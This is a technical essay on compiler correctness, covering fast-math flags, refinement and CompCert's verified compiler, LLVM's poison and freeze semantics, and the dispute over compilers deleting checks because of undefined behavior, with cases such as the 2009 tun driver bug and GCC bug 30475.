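Compilers are much more careful to preserve rounding behavior than code meant to erase a password. A double-precision floating-point number has 53 significant bits, so it can represent only even whole numbers between 2^53, about 9 × 10^15, and 2^54. 10^16 + 1 lies halfway between 10^16 and 10^16 + 2, and the usual rounding rule gives 10^16. So (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1.

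Adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the total. A program can print that total, so the as-if rule stops a compiler from reordering the additions, even when doing so would make the program faster. Many processors can add several pairs of numbers at once, so a compiler could speed up a loop that sums an array by keeping several partial sums and combining them at the end. This is safe for unsigned integers, which give the same total in any order, even if the sum wraps around.

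If an array holds 10^16, 1, −10^16 and 1, adding the numbers from left to right gives 10^16, then 0, then 1. Adding the first and third numbers separately from the second and fourth gives 0 + 2 = 2, which happens to be the exact answer. The compiled loop must still return 1, because the source specifies the order of the additions and the compiler has no permission to change it.

A programmer who does not need that order can grant permission. In LLVM's IR, individual floating-point instructions can carry fast-math flags, each of which is a separate license:

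| Flag | What the compiler may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `reassoc` | Regroup operations, even if rounding changes | Sum an array in several parts |
| `nnan` | Assume that no operand or result is NaN | Replace `x != x` with false |
| `ninf` | Assume that no operand or result is infinite | Delete a check for infinity |
| `nsz` | Ignore the difference between +0 and −0 | Replace `x + 0.0` with `x` |

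NaN, short for "not a number", is the result of an operation such as 0/0. It compares unequal even to itself, so programs often use `x != x` to test for bad data. By setting the `nnan` flag, the programmer promises that NaN will never occur, and a program that relies on detecting bad data may stop working if it does. Someone who only wants faster sums needs `reassoc`, which allows slightly different results, but not `nnan`. The compiler option `-ffast-math` turns on both, along with other flags.

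Compilers preserve rounding by default because source code can specify it. The code fixes the order of the additions, and each addition has a definite result, which the compiler preserves unless somebody explicitly allows it to change. Before `memset_explicit`, standard C had no widely supported way to require that memory be erased, so compilers had no such requirement to preserve. A comment saying "wipe the password" would not have helped, because compilers discard comments.

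*Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting disagreement, in which compiler developers expect users to follow the language specification and understand all its assumptions, while users may wrongly believe that their code is secure. Once the language has a way to state a property, both sides can refer to it. Until then, a programmer who needs the property has to inspect the compiled program, and inspect it again after each compiler upgrade.

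### A license that covered the whole process

Permissions also need a limited scope. In 2022 a programmer loading certain Python packages noticed a warning that the smallest subnormal number was zero. Subnormals are numbers too close to zero for the usual floating-point format to hold at full precision, which in double precision means below about 2.2 × 10^−308. They ensure that subtracting two different numbers never gives zero.

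Suppose a program checks that *x* and *y* differ and then computes 1/(*x* − *y*). If *x* is 4 × 10^−308 and *y* is 3 × 10^−308, their difference is 10^−308, a subnormal, and the result is about 10^308. If the processor replaces subnormals with zero, the program divides by zero despite its check.

moyix (2022), in *Someone's Been Messing With My Subnormals!*, traced the warning to gevent, a networking library with no evident need for special arithmetic. Its developers had built it with `-Ofast`, an option that sounds like a harmless request for speed but includes `-ffast-math`. When someone built a shared library this way, GCC and Clang added a small piece of startup code to it. As soon as any program loaded the library, this code switched the processor to a mode that treats subnormals as zero, and the switch affected the whole process.

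*Gevent breaks floating point subnormals* explains that the mode consists of two settings, one that makes operations treat subnormal inputs as zero and one that replaces subnormal results with zero. A numerical program could therefore get different answers because another package had loaded gevent, even though the program's developers had never agreed to this.

gevent's developers had already tried to fix the problem by adding `-fno-fast-math`, but this did not cancel the effect of `-Ofast`. moyix then scanned about 2.4 million library files from Python's public package index and found the startup code in 5,830 of them, which belonged to 49 packages. At least three of these packages had apparently copied their build settings from gevent. More than 2,500 packages could expose their users to the problem, mostly because they depended on one of the 49.

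On a Java developers' mailing list, Daugherty (2022) quoted Andrew Haley's report that such libraries also break Java's floating-point rules. Haley suggested saving the processor's settings before Java loads a library and restoring them afterwards, but acknowledged that this would not catch every case.

According to trofi's *-Ofast and -ffast-math non-local effects*, GCC 13 stopped adding the startup code to shared libraries, and Clang 19 was to do the same. But a main program built with `-Ofast` can still change the arithmetic of every library it uses. Library developers rarely run their tests in that mode, so the errors may first appear in users' real data.

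## Refinement, or when a changed program still counts as correct

The as-if rule lets a compiler pick any execution that the source program permits, and flags such as `reassoc` allow more. Proving that a rewrite stays within these limits requires a mathematical definition of a program's behavior and a way to compare two programs' behaviors.

### Behaviors as traces

*A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) defines a program's behavior by its exchanges with its surroundings. An event is a call to an external function, such as the operating system's function for writing to the screen, along with its arguments and return value. A trace is the sequence of events in one execution. If the program stops, its behavior is the trace and the exit code. If it runs forever, its behavior is the trace, which may be infinite, and the fact that it never stops. A program stuck in an empty loop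 therefore behaves differently from one that stops at once, even though neither produces any events.

A program may have several behaviors on the same input. The earlier call `add(a(), b())`, for example, may print "ab" or "ba". Let Beh(*P*, *i*) be the set of behaviors that a program *P* may have on input *i*. Call the program before a rewrite the source *S* and the program after it the target *T*, even if both are in the compiler's IR. Then *T* refines *S* if

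Beh(*T*, *i*) ⊆ Beh(*S*, *i*) for every input *i*.

In words, everything the target might do is something the source might have done.

If *S* executes an undefined operation on input *i*, the language requires nothing, so Beh(*S*, *i*) contains every possible behavior and any target is correct on that input. LLVM applies this even to output that comes before the undefined operation. According to its manual on undefined behavior, the compiler may delete a call to `printf` that is certain to return if an undefined operation follows it. The current C++ draft makes the set smaller by requiring every behavior in it to begin with the output that the program had already delivered.

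### Why equality is too strict

Leroy gives two reasons why compilers can't be required to keep the two sets equal. First, a compiled version of `add(a(), b())` normally evaluates its arguments in one fixed order, so it has one behavior where the source has two. Second, a program may contain a division whose result is never used. If the divisor is zero, the source is undefined, but a compiler that deletes the division produces a program that runs normally. Requiring equality would forbid this deletion because it removes an error.

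Even ordinary addition changes meaning during compilation. C guarantees the sum of two `int` values only within a range that each implementation chooses, which may be as small as −32,767 to 32,767. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that the translation to LLVM's IR typically widens this to the full 32-bit range, and that the processor then gives a result even for sums outside that range, by wrapping around. Each step guarantees more than the one before, so reversing a step would remove guarantees.

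Lopes and Regehr use two small functions to show why the direction of a replacement matters. One returns `x / y`. The other returns 8888 if `y` is 0, and `x / y` otherwise. An optimizer may replace the first function with the second, because division by zero is undefined and any result is allowed, including 8888. It may not replace the second with the first, because a caller who passes 0 would no longer be guaranteed 8888.

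Refinement is stricter than meeting a specification. Suppose the specification is "print a prime number", the source prints 7, and the target prints 11. The target meets the specification but does not refine the source. Leroy points out that checking only the specification would allow more optimizations, but a change to the specification could then require a new proof. A refinement proof would not have to be redone, because refinement preserves every specification of observable behavior that the source satisfies.

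The loop version of `unique` allows exactly one result for each list of numbers. When a source program allows only one result, refinement is the same as equality, so `list(set(items))` does not refine the loop. An optimizer that uses a reference program as its specification may choose only among the results that program allows.

### LLVM's definition

A compiler usually rewrites a few instructions at a time, so it needs a definition of refinement that applies to pieces of a program. LLVM's definition compares functions and distinguishes two degrees of undefined behavior. Operations such as division by zero, which cause most processors to interrupt the program, trigger immediate undefined behavior. Milder errors produce poison, a marker for an invalid result. For example, an addition with the flag `nsw`, for "no signed wrap", returns poison if it overflows.

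Most instructions return poison if any of their inputs is poison. Poison does no harm as long as nothing important depends on it, but branching on it or dividing by it is immediate undefined behavior.

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, give the definition in three cases, which must hold for every input:

| What the source does | What the target may do |
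|---|---|
| Executes immediate undefined behavior | Anything |
| Returns poison | Return poison or any value, without immediate undefined behavior |
| Returns a well-defined value | Return the same value, without immediate undefined behavior |

The fuller definition in *Alive2*, by Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), also compares the contents of memory.

### One comparison on 8-bit numbers

An optimizer might replace `x + 1 > x` with `true`. If `x` is a signed 8-bit integer, it has 256 possible values, from −128 to 127. For the 255 values below 127, `x + 1` is greater than `x`, so both versions return true, which leaves only `x = 127` to check.

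If the addition wraps around, 127 + 1 is −128. The source then compares −128 with 127 and returns false, so the rewrite is invalid. If overflow yields poison instead, the comparison also yields poison. The target may then return any value, including true, so the rewrite is valid.

The reverse rewrite, from `true` to `x + 1 > x`, is invalid in both cases. When `x` is 127, the source returns true, but the target returns false in one case and poison in the other.

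LLVM's developers had earlier tried `undef`, which is weaker than poison. An `undef` value stands for an arbitrary value of its type, and the compiler may choose whichever is convenient. *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM* (Regehr, 2017) shows that this is not enough for the comparison, because no signed 8-bit number is greater than 127. Even if the compiler can choose any result for 127 + 1, the source can only return false.

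| Result of 127 + 1 | `x + 1 > x` at *x* = 127 | Rewrite to `true` |
|---|---|---|
| −128 (wraps around) | false | invalid |
| `undef` | false | invalid |
| poison | poison | valid |
| immediate undefined behavior | undefined | valid |

Each use of `undef` may also give a different value. If `x` is `undef`, `x * 2` can be any even number, but `x + x` can be 3 + 4, or 7. Refinement therefore forbids rewriting the multiplication as an addition, because that adds behaviors. LLVM's manual now discourages using `undef` except for reads of uninitialized memory.

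### Moving work out of a loop

The last row of the table raises the question of why LLVM doesn't treat overflow as immediate undefined behavior, which would be simpler. The answer has to do with loops. This one computes the same sum each time round:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; ++i)
    a[i] = x + 1;
```

A compiler can save time by computing `x + 1` once, before the loop. But if `n` is 0, the new version performs an addition that the original never does. If `x` is also 127 in signed 8-bit arithmetic, that addition overflows and produces a poison value, but nothing uses the value, so the function still returns normally. If overflow were immediate undefined behavior, the compiler would have made a correct program undefined.

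Division has exactly this problem:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; ++i)
    a[i] = 100 / k;
```

Suppose the compiler moves the division to a line before the loop, `int q = 100 / k;`, and stores `q` in the array. For *n* = 0 and *k* = 0, the original does nothing and returns, but the new version divides by zero. A test with *n* = 5 and *k* = 4 would find no difference, because the two versions differ only when the loop doesn't run and *k* is 0.

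### Rewrites with conditions

Moving the division is valid if the compiler knows that `k` is an ordinary number other than zero. A precondition is a requirement like this one, which makes an otherwise invalid rewrite valid.

Another example is replacing `x / 2` with `x >> 1`, which shifts the bits of `x` one place to the right and is often faster. For *x* = 7 both give 3. For *x* = −7 the division rounds toward zero and gives −3, while the shift rounds down and gives −4. The rewrite is valid under the precondition *x* ≥ 0. Liao and colleagues write such rules in the form

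*x* ≥ 0 ⊨ `x / 2` ⇒ `x >> 1`

To check a rule, they add its precondition to the source as an assumption. Inputs that violate it cause immediate undefined behavior in the source, so the target may do anything on them, and the definition of refinement needs no extra case.

The compiler has to establish the precondition before it uses the rule, for instance from an enclosing `if (x >= 0)`. It can make subtle mistakes in doing so. *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017) discusses an LLVM analysis that recognizes powers of two. Given `k = 1 << y`, it reports that `k` is a power of two, which suggests that `k` can't be zero and that dividing by it is safe. But shifting an 8-bit number by 8 or more places yields poison. If a loop contains `100 / k`, and *y* = 9 and the loop doesn't run, moving the division out of the loop introduces a division by poison. The analysis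 is right only for values that are not poison. Many of LLVM's analyses have this limitation, because they could rarely conclude anything if they took poison into account.

Compilers also record facts in the IR for later passes. Swift stops a program when an addition overflows. If the compiler can show that an addition never overflows, it removes the overflow check and marks the addition with flags such as `nsw`. About one in eight additions in Swift's benchmark suite carries such a flag.

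A pass that rearranges code must remove any flag that is no longer justified. In 8-bit arithmetic, (−100 + 100) + 100 stays in range. Regrouped as −100 + (100 + 100), it has an intermediate sum of 200, which overflows. With wraparound the final result is still 100, but with `nsw` left on the additions it is poison. Lee and colleagues report that LLVM and Microsoft's compiler both produced incorrect programs because regrouping kept such a flag and a later pass relied on it.

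### From one pass to a whole compiler

A compiler may run dozens of passes, and nobody could prove a theorem about every combination. Refinement makes this unnecessary because it is transitive. If one pass turns *P*₁ into *P*₂ and another turns *P*₂ into *P*₃, and both passes are correct, then

Beh(*P*₃, *i*) ⊆ Beh(*P*₂, *i*) ⊆ Beh(*P*₁, *i*).

So *P*₃ refines *P*₁, and a compiler writer only has to compare each pass's output with its input. LLVM's definition also works across function calls. Lopes and colleagues show that if each function in a program refines the version it replaces, the new program refines the original, provided that each rewrite stays within one function.

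The argument depends on *P*₂ meaning the same thing in both comparisons. A compiler therefore needs one definition of what each IR program may do, and every pass must follow it.

### The CompCert theorem

CompCert, a C compiler, has a formal proof that it satisfies this condition. Every language it uses, from C through eight intermediate languages to assembly, has a mathematical definition. According to CompCert's manual, its developers proved each of its 15 passes correct separately and then combined the proofs.

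Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, expresses the property as

*S* safe ⟹ (∀*B*, *C* ⇓ *B* ⟹ *S* ⇓ *B*)

Here *S* is the source program, *C* is the compiled program, and *S* ⇓ *B* means *S* can execute with behavior *B*. "Safe" means no execution of *S* "goes wrong", CompCert's term for performing an undefined operation. The theorem is that this property holds whenever the compiler produces *C* from *S* without reporting an error. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show that CompCert is useful.

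The proof starts with the behavior of the source and shows that the compiled program has the same one, which is the opposite direction from the formula. Normally this wouldn't rule out the compiled program having other behaviors too, but the assembly language in the proof is deterministic, so the compiled program has only one behavior on any given input.

#### How a simulation proof works

Leroy shows that two programs have the same behavior by using a simulation, which is a relation between their states. A state includes the current position in the code and the values of all variables. The proof has to show that the programs start in related states, that each source step has matching target steps that produce the same events and lead to related states, and that related final states give the same exit code.

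A compiler deleted the unused variable `weeks` from the function `seconds`. A source state and a target state are related if they are at corresponding points in the code and agree on every variable except `weeks`. When the source computes `weeks = days / 7`, the target does nothing, and the states stay related. Both programs then return `days * per_day`, and the results match because related states agree on `days` and `per_day`.

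Letting the target take no steps creates a loophole. Suppose a faulty pass deletes an infinite empty loop that comes before a line printing "done". Every iteration in the source could match zero steps in the target, and the states would always be related, yet only the target would print "done". Leroy closes the loophole by requiring a measure, such as a natural number, that decreases whenever the source takes a step and the target doesn't. A natural number can't decrease forever, so the source can't keep running forever while the target takes no steps. No such measure exists for the infinite loop, but for `seconds` it can be the number of deleted statements still ahead.

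Most of the work is finding the right relation. CompCert's register allocation assigns each variable to a processor register or a place in memory. Variables that the program needs at different times can share a register, so the relation can't require every variable to keep its value. It requires agreement only on the variables whose current values the program may still use.

#### What the theorem assumes

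If the source program goes wrong, CompCert's correctness theorem gives no guarantee about the result. But CompCert defines some operations that the C standard leaves undefined, including signed overflow. When `x` is the largest `int`, `x + 1` overflows and can't return a greater value, so `x + 1 > x` is false and CompCert may not rewrite it as `true`. The same C program can therefore have more behaviors under one definition of C than under another, and a rewrite that is correct for LLVM can be incorrect for CompCert.

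The mathematical definitions of C and assembly must also match the C standard and the actual processor, which Leroy calls "perhaps the most delicate issue". About 10% of the compiler's algorithms remain unproved, including assembling and linking. Users have to trust the proof assistant, Rocq (formerly Coq), and the tools that turn the verified compiler into an executable program. In the version Leroy describes, the proof also assumes that memory never runs out. Observable behavior excludes running time, as it does in the C standard.

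The guarantee is still valuable. CompCert's manual quotes a study by Yang and colleagues that tested C compilers with random programs. Every other compiler they tested had errors in its middle passes, but in six years of processor time, the tests found no incorrect code from the version of CompCert under development in early 2011. By 2009, the development had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines, 76% of which were the correctness proof. The compiled programs run about 10% slower than those from GCC at its lowest regular optimization level, and CompCert does not yet optimize loops.

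### Two reasonable passes that disagreed

LLVM had many more optimizations but no complete mathematical definition of its IR. Lee and colleagues found that some of its passes relied on incompatible semantics for the same instructions. The passes conflicted most clearly over what happens when a program branches on a poison value.

One of the passes, loop unswitching, moves a decision out of a loop if the answer is the same every time:

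```c
while (c) {                   if (c2) {
    if (c2) { foo(); }            while (c) { foo(); }
    else    { bar(); }        } else {
}                                 while (c) { bar(); }
                              }
```

The version on the right tests `c2` once instead of in every iteration. If `c` is false from the start, the original never tests `c2`, but the rewrite still does, so it adds a branch on poison when `c2` is poison. This is acceptable only if such a branch simply goes one way or the other, which is harmless here because neither loop will run.

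Global value numbering looks for expressions that must have the same value and keeps only one of them:

```c
t = x + 1;
if (t == y) {
    w = x + 1;
    foo(w);
}
```

Inside the `if`, the values of `t`, `w` and `y` are equal, so the pass may replace `foo(w)` with `foo(y)` and drop the second addition. Now let `x` be 4 and `y` be poison, which makes the comparison poison too. If a branch on poison can go either way, the program may enter the block, where the original calls `foo(5)` but the new version calls `foo` with poison and is therefore less defined. The rewrite is correct only if branching on poison is immediate undefined behavior, because then the original was already undefined.

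| Meaning of a branch on poison | Loop unswitching | Global value numbering |
|---|---|---|
| Goes either way | correct | incorrect |
| Immediate undefined behavior | incorrect | correct |

Either meaning would have been sensible, and each pass was correct under one of them. CompCert uses the stricter meaning, so it can't perform loop unswitching.

The conflict produced wrong results in a C program that, as far as its reporter could tell, contained no undefined behavior. This is a slightly condensed version of the function in Lopes (2017), in *Loop unswtich and GVN interact badly and miscompile*:

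```c
int f(int n) {
    int unset;
    maybe_init(&unset);      /* does nothing */
    int limit = n, total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < limit; i++) {
        total++;
        if (always_false && unset != n + 10)
            total++;
        limit = n + 10;
    }
    return total;
}
```

For *n* = 10, the first iteration raises the limit to 20, so the loop runs 20 times and the function should return 20. The program never reads `unset`, because `always_false` is 0. LLVM went wrong in these steps:

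1. A pass moved the comparison of `unset` with `n + 10` to a point before the loop. This was harmless, because nothing yet depended on the result.
2. Loop unswitching made two copies of the loop and added a branch on that comparison to choose between them.
3. In the copy for the case where the two values are equal, global value numbering replaced `n + 10` with `unset`.
4. The loop now compared `i` with a variable that had no value. It stopped after one iteration, and the program printed 1.

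### Freezing a value

Lee and colleagues proposed making every branch on poison immediate undefined behavior, which suits global value numbering. To repair loop unswitching, they proposed adding an instruction called `freeze`, which returns an ordinary value unchanged. If the input is poison, `freeze` returns an arbitrary ordinary value, and every use of that result gets the same value.

The repaired pass writes `if (freeze(c2))` in front of the two loops, and the new program refines the old one in every case. If `c2` is not poison, the program behaves as before. If `c2` is poison and the loop doesn't run, `freeze` returns an arbitrary value that selects one of the two loops, but neither loop's body would run. If `c2` is poison and the loop does run, the original would have branched on poison in its first iteration, so the new program may do anything.

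A compiler may not move a `freeze` from before a loop into the loop, because each iteration could then produce a different value where the source had only one.

Developers also worried about speed, since passes that don't recognize a new instruction may stop optimizing around it. In a prototype that changed 578 lines of LLVM, SPEC CPU 2006 running times changed by at most 1.6% in either direction, and compile times mostly stayed within 1%. The researchers submitted the loop unswitching fix to LLVM as *Adding Freeze instruction and fix loop unswitch* (2017). Lee's *A Validated Semantics for LLVM IR* (2021) reports that freeze became an official instruction in LLVM 10.0. LLVM's manual now describes branching on poison as immediate undefined behavior.

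Like branches, the `select` instruction, which chooses between two values, had no agreed meaning. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible rules for how it should treat poison, and different parts of LLVM were using several of them. Their slides compare five rules against six kinds of rewrite, and no rule makes all six correct. The researchers found the conflicts with an automatic refinement checker, but it could not determine which rule to adopt. They explained the options to LLVM's developers, who agreed on a rule, and the researchers then helped correct the specification and the passes that broke it.

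## Undefined behavior and the dispute over exploiting it

Refinement lets a compiler do anything on an input for which the source program executes an undefined operation. In practice, compilers use this freedom mainly to assume that the conditions that would make an operation undefined never occur, and they simplify other code accordingly. This sometimes removes code the programmer wrote to guard against those same conditions. Compiler writers and users have argued for decades about whether compilers should do this.

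### A test that came one line too late

In 2009 a function in tun, a Linux driver for virtual network devices, began roughly like this:

```c
struct tun_struct *tun = __tun_get(tfile);
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;    /* uses the pointer */
if (!tun)                     /* tests whether it is null */
    return POLLERR;
```

A null pointer refers to no object, and `tun` could be null here. The test was there to catch that, but by then the program had already used the pointer. Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, explain how GCC dealt with the code:

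1. Reading `tun->sk` is undefined if `tun` is null.
2. In every execution with defined behavior, `tun` is therefore not null after the second line.
3. The test is then always false, so GCC deleted it, along with the `return`.

Usually this would have done little harm. No memory normally exists at address zero, so using a null pointer makes the processor raise an error, and the kernel ends the process. But as Corbet (2009) explains in *Null pointers, one month later*, a program could ask Linux to put memory at address zero, and the kernel can still access a program's memory while working for it. A kernel setting was supposed to block such requests, but attackers could get around it on many systems.

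If memory is mapped at address zero, the read in the second line succeeds. The test would then have returned an error and stopped the attack. Without the test, the kernel continued with data that the attacker had put at address zero, which let an ordinary user take over the system.

Brad Spengler disclosed the vulnerability on July 16, 2009. According to Corbet, it affected few users because distributors had not yet adopted that version of the kernel. The Register (2009) reported that the code "correctly checks" the pointer and that the compiler removes the check, but a correct check would have come before the first use. Commenters on a diary entry by the security institute SANS disagreed about whether to blame the compiler or an ordinary coding mistake. The attack required both the mistake and the compiler's removal of the check, as well as memory at address zero.

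The kernel's developers now compile it with `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`, which prevents step 2. In a discussion archived by Openwall (2021), one developer could not see the point of the option and considered proposing its removal, until another recalled the "famous tun.c bug".

### An overflow check that could not fail

GCC bug 30475 concerns a check that is wrong in a less visible way. In January 2007 a programmer reported it under the name felix-gcc (2007), in *assert(int+100 > int) optimized away*. The test program contained a function like this one:

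```c
int foo(int a) {
    assert(a + 100 > a);
    printf("%d %d\n", a + 100, a);
    return a;
}
```

`assert` stops the program if its condition is false. The largest `int` is usually 2,147,483,647, and on ordinary processors adding 100 to it wraps around to −2,147,483,549. The programmer expected this to make the condition false, but GCC assumed that signed addition never overflows, so it treated the condition as always true, just as LLVM may replace `x + 1 > x` with `true`. The program printed the negative sum. With `unsigned` in place of `int`, felix-gcc noted, the assertion failed as intended, because C defines unsigned addition to wrap.

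A GCC maintainer, Pinski, closed the report as invalid within five minutes. Over the following week, felix-gcc reopened it and the maintainers closed it again at least ten times. The two sides also disagreed about whether the behavior was new. felix-gcc ran the program with GCC 2.95.3, released in 2001, and the assertion failed as it should. Another maintainer ran it with the same version and the assertion was gone. A third participant pointed out that only one of them had turned on optimization.

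The maintainers recommended testing before the addition instead of after it:

```c
if (a > INT_MAX - 100)
    abort();
```

`INT_MAX` is the largest `int`, so the subtraction can't overflow, and the compiler has no grounds for deleting the test. felix-gcc objected that this works only if one knows the type of `a`. The original check worked for every integer type, including types defined by an application, which may have no equivalent of `INT_MAX`.

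felix-gcc also denied relying on undefined behavior at all. GCC was welcome to return 23 as the result of the addition. But if it returned a negative number, it should not then skip code that tests for negative numbers. Ian Lance Taylor, a GCC developer, replied that this would be implementation-defined behavior, and that undefined behavior carries no such promise.

The demand is coherent, since LLVM's `freeze` instruction gives this kind of value, arbitrary but the same at every use. But it would not have made the check reliable. Suppose `a` is 2,147,483,597, which is 50 below the maximum. The sum overflows, and a compiler allowed to choose any `int` could choose 2,147,483,647, which is greater than `a`, so the assertion would pass. The check catches every overflow only if signed addition wraps, which C does not guarantee.

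The report led to no change. *Controversy and exploitability of gcc issue 30475* (Guninski, 2019) found that GCC still removed the check when optimizing, and that Clang did too with some settings.

### Time travel

In the tun driver, the compiler reasoned from an undefined operation to code that came after it. It can also reason backwards. Herring's C++ proposal P1494 uses an example like this:

```cpp
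void bad(const char *msg) {
    std::fputs(msg, stderr);
}

void inc(int *p) {
    if (!p) bad("Null!\n");
    ++*p;
}
```

If `p` is null, `inc` prints a warning and then tries to add 1 to `*p`. If the compiler can rely on `fputs` always returning, it can infer that execution will reach the last line, where dereferencing the null pointer is undefined. Every call with a null pointer therefore has undefined behavior, and under the C++ rules before C++26 the compiler could delete both the test and the warning. The program might then crash without printing the warning that would have explained the crash.

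Programmers call this time travel because an operation that has not happened yet cancels the effects of earlier code. If `bad` ended by calling `abort`, the program would stop before reaching the undefined operation, and the compiler would have to keep the test.

Herring notes that current compilers don't do this to `inc`. Usually they can't, because a function whose code isn't available to them might stop the program before it reaches the later operation.

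The rule has no such limit. In *It's Time to Get Serious About Exploiting Undefined Behavior*, Regehr imagines adding the line `-1<<1;` to the start of any C program. C99 leaves this shift undefined, so the program has no defined execution, and a compiler could report success without generating any code. Putting the line at the end would have the same effect, as long as the program has no other way to exit. Regehr presents this as a serious plan for faster software, but explains in the comments that the point was to show how absurd the situation already was.

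### "The program broke the rules"

People who defend these optimizations argue that C's rules are public, and that the compiler follows them but the programs in question don't. Pinski told felix-gcc that the code was written in a different language, one where signed overflow wraps, and that GCC is a C compiler.

The rules are not arbitrary either. The standard leaves many operations undefined because processors disagree about them. Wang and colleagues give the example of shifting a 32-bit 1 to the left by too many places:

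| Shift | ARM | PowerPC | x86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| by 32 places | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| by 64 places | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the standard prescribed one of these results, compilers for the other processors would have to add instructions to nearly every shift.

Critics answer that a program people have tested and use is a better guide to what they want than the standard is. The computer scientist Anton Ertl argued in *What Every Compiler Writer Should Know About Programmers* (2015) that compilers exist to serve such programs, and that a new compiler version should keep them working even where the standard allows it to break them. Torvalds had taken much the same position on `memcpy`. Victor Yodaiken's *How ISO C Became Unusable for Operating Systems Development* (2021) adds that operating systems need operations that ISO C leaves undefined, so a strict reading of the standard excludes the kind of program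 C was created for.

Regehr's essay strengthens the critics' case. Most of the integer programs in SPEC CPU 2006, a standard benchmark suite, executed undefined operations during a normal run. GCC and Clang did too, even when compiling an empty program. If executing one undefined operation voids every guarantee about a program's behavior, hardly any large C program has such guarantees.

But working code doesn't always have one behavior that a compiler could preserve. Wang and colleagues describe how the Postgres database had to guard against dividing −2^63 by −1, because the result, 2^63, is one more than the largest 64-bit integer. Postgres did the division first and then checked whether the result had wrapped around to a negative number. This worked on 32-bit x86, where the compiler called a library function that returned −2^63. On 64-bit x86, the processor's own division instruction raises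 an error instead, so anyone who could submit a query could crash the server. The developers had tried this division in 2006 and concluded that it "seemed OK", probably because they tested on a 32-bit system. A compiler designed to preserve the behavior of tested programs would have had to choose between these two behaviors.

Pinski also objected that turning these optimizations off by default would slow down the programs of people who had written their checks correctly. A participant named Andreas replied that nobody would go through millions of lines of existing code to find the incorrect ones. Andreas had asked C programmers, some with over 20 years of experience, and all of them had assumed that signed addition behaves as it does on the processor. The sample was small and informal, but their answers fit the larger survey by Memarian and colleagues, in which many programmers expected C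 to allow more than the standard does.

The defenders are right that the compiler conforms to the standard, and Wang and colleagues agree that deleting such code is not a compiler bug. The mistake is the programmer's, but mistakes like this are common, and the standard doesn't settle what compilers should do about them.

### "The compiler cannot tell what the programmer meant"

Programs are full of tests that really are unnecessary, and users want compilers to remove them. Wang and colleagues found a null test in the Linux kernel on a pointer that the calling code had already guaranteed was not null. It has the same form as the test in tun:

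```c
struct p9_trans_rdma *rdma = c->trans;
/* ... */
if (c)
    c->status = Disconnected;
```

Here deleting the test is harmless. Nothing in these lines shows that, and nothing in tun's code showed that its test mattered.

LLVM generally didn't warn programmers when it deleted code for this reason. Chris Lattner, who started LLVM, explained why in *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior* (2011). These optimizations happen all the time in correct code, so there would be far too many warnings. And by the time LLVM deletes a test, many passes may have rewritten the code around it, which makes it hard to explain the deletion in terms of what the programmer wrote.

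Wang and colleagues tried to produce useful warnings with a separate tool called Stack. It looks for unstable code, their term for code that a compiler may change only because of undefined behavior. Stack simplifies a program twice, first assuming nothing about undefined operations and then assuming that they never happen. Code that disappears only the second time is unstable.

In the tun driver, Stack checks whether the program can ever reach `return POLLERR` by passing a formula to a solver. The program reaches that line if `tun` is null, which is possible, so the first check finds the line reachable. The second check adds the assumption that the earlier `tun->sk` was valid, which means `tun` is not null. No value of `tun` satisfies both conditions, so Stack reports that the line is unreachable under that assumption and identifies `tun->sk` as the cause.

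Analyzing the Linux kernel this way took 62 minutes, compared with 33 minutes to build it. That is slow for something a developer runs many times a day, but practical as an occasional check. Stack still can't determine intent, and it would also flag the harmless test on `c`, but it can separate tests that are useless under any reading of C from those that are useless only if the programmer never makes a mistake. The second group is much smaller than the list Lattner worried about, so the argument from intent is stronger against perfect warnings than against useful ones.

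### How much code compilers may delete

Wang and colleagues also used Stack to measure how common the problem is. They began by compiling six small checks, including `x + 100 < x` and a null test placed after the pointer is used, with 12 C compilers. Each compiler deleted at least one. GCC deleted more of them over time. Version 2.95.3 deleted one, version 3.4.6 two, version 4.2.1 three, and version 4.8.1, released in 2013, five. A later version of a compiler may therefore delete code that the current version keeps.

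Between July 2012 and March 2013, researchers ran Stack on large systems programs and reported the bugs it found. Developers confirmed and fixed 160 new ones, including 32 in the Linux kernel. The most common cause was the use of null pointers, which accounted for 44 bugs, while signed overflow caused 23.

One of the bugs was in plan9port, a collection of Unix tools. A function that prints integers handled a negative number *k* by printing a minus sign and then calling itself with −*k*. The smallest `int` has no positive counterpart, so the programmer first tested whether `-k >= 0`. Because *k* was negative at that point, GCC treated −*k* as always positive and removed the test. Given the smallest `int`, the program printed minus signs forever.

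They then ran Stack on the whole archive of Debian, a Linux distribution. Of the 8,575 packages that contained C or C++ code, 3,471 (40%) had at least one piece of unstable code.

That figure doesn't mean that 40% of packages were vulnerable or that existing compilers broke them. The researchers went through all 68 reports for Postgres by hand:

| What Stack had found in Postgres | Reports |
|---|---|
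| Bugs that the developers fixed promptly | 9 |
| Checks that at least one existing compiler deleted | 29 |
| Checks that no compiler in the survey deleted yet | 26 |
| Redundant code, which a compiler may safely delete | 4 |

The researchers call the 26 checks time bombs. One of them came from the fix for the division bug. The researchers had suggested comparing the number with −2^63 directly, but the developers preferred a test that negates the number and checks whether its sign changes. Negating −2^63 overflows, so a future compiler may delete that test too.

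Stack also missed three of ten known examples from real systems, partly because its developers had left out two kinds of undefined behavior that GCC already warned about. The Debian figure is best read as a rough count of packages containing code that relies on more than C guarantees.

### "The assumption makes programs faster"

None of this would be worth tolerating if it gained nothing. The usual example of the gain is a loop:

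```c
for (int i = 0; i <= n; ++i)
    a[i] = 42;
```

On a 64-bit processor, memory addresses have 64 bits but `i` has only 32, so a literal translation converts `i` to 64 bits in every iteration. A compiler that assumes `i` never overflows can store it as a 64-bit number from the start. This would be wrong if overflow wrapped around, because with `n` at the largest `int`, `i` would become negative and the loop would continue. *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (Popescu and Lopes, 2025) reports that the change makes this loop up to 40% faster on some processors.

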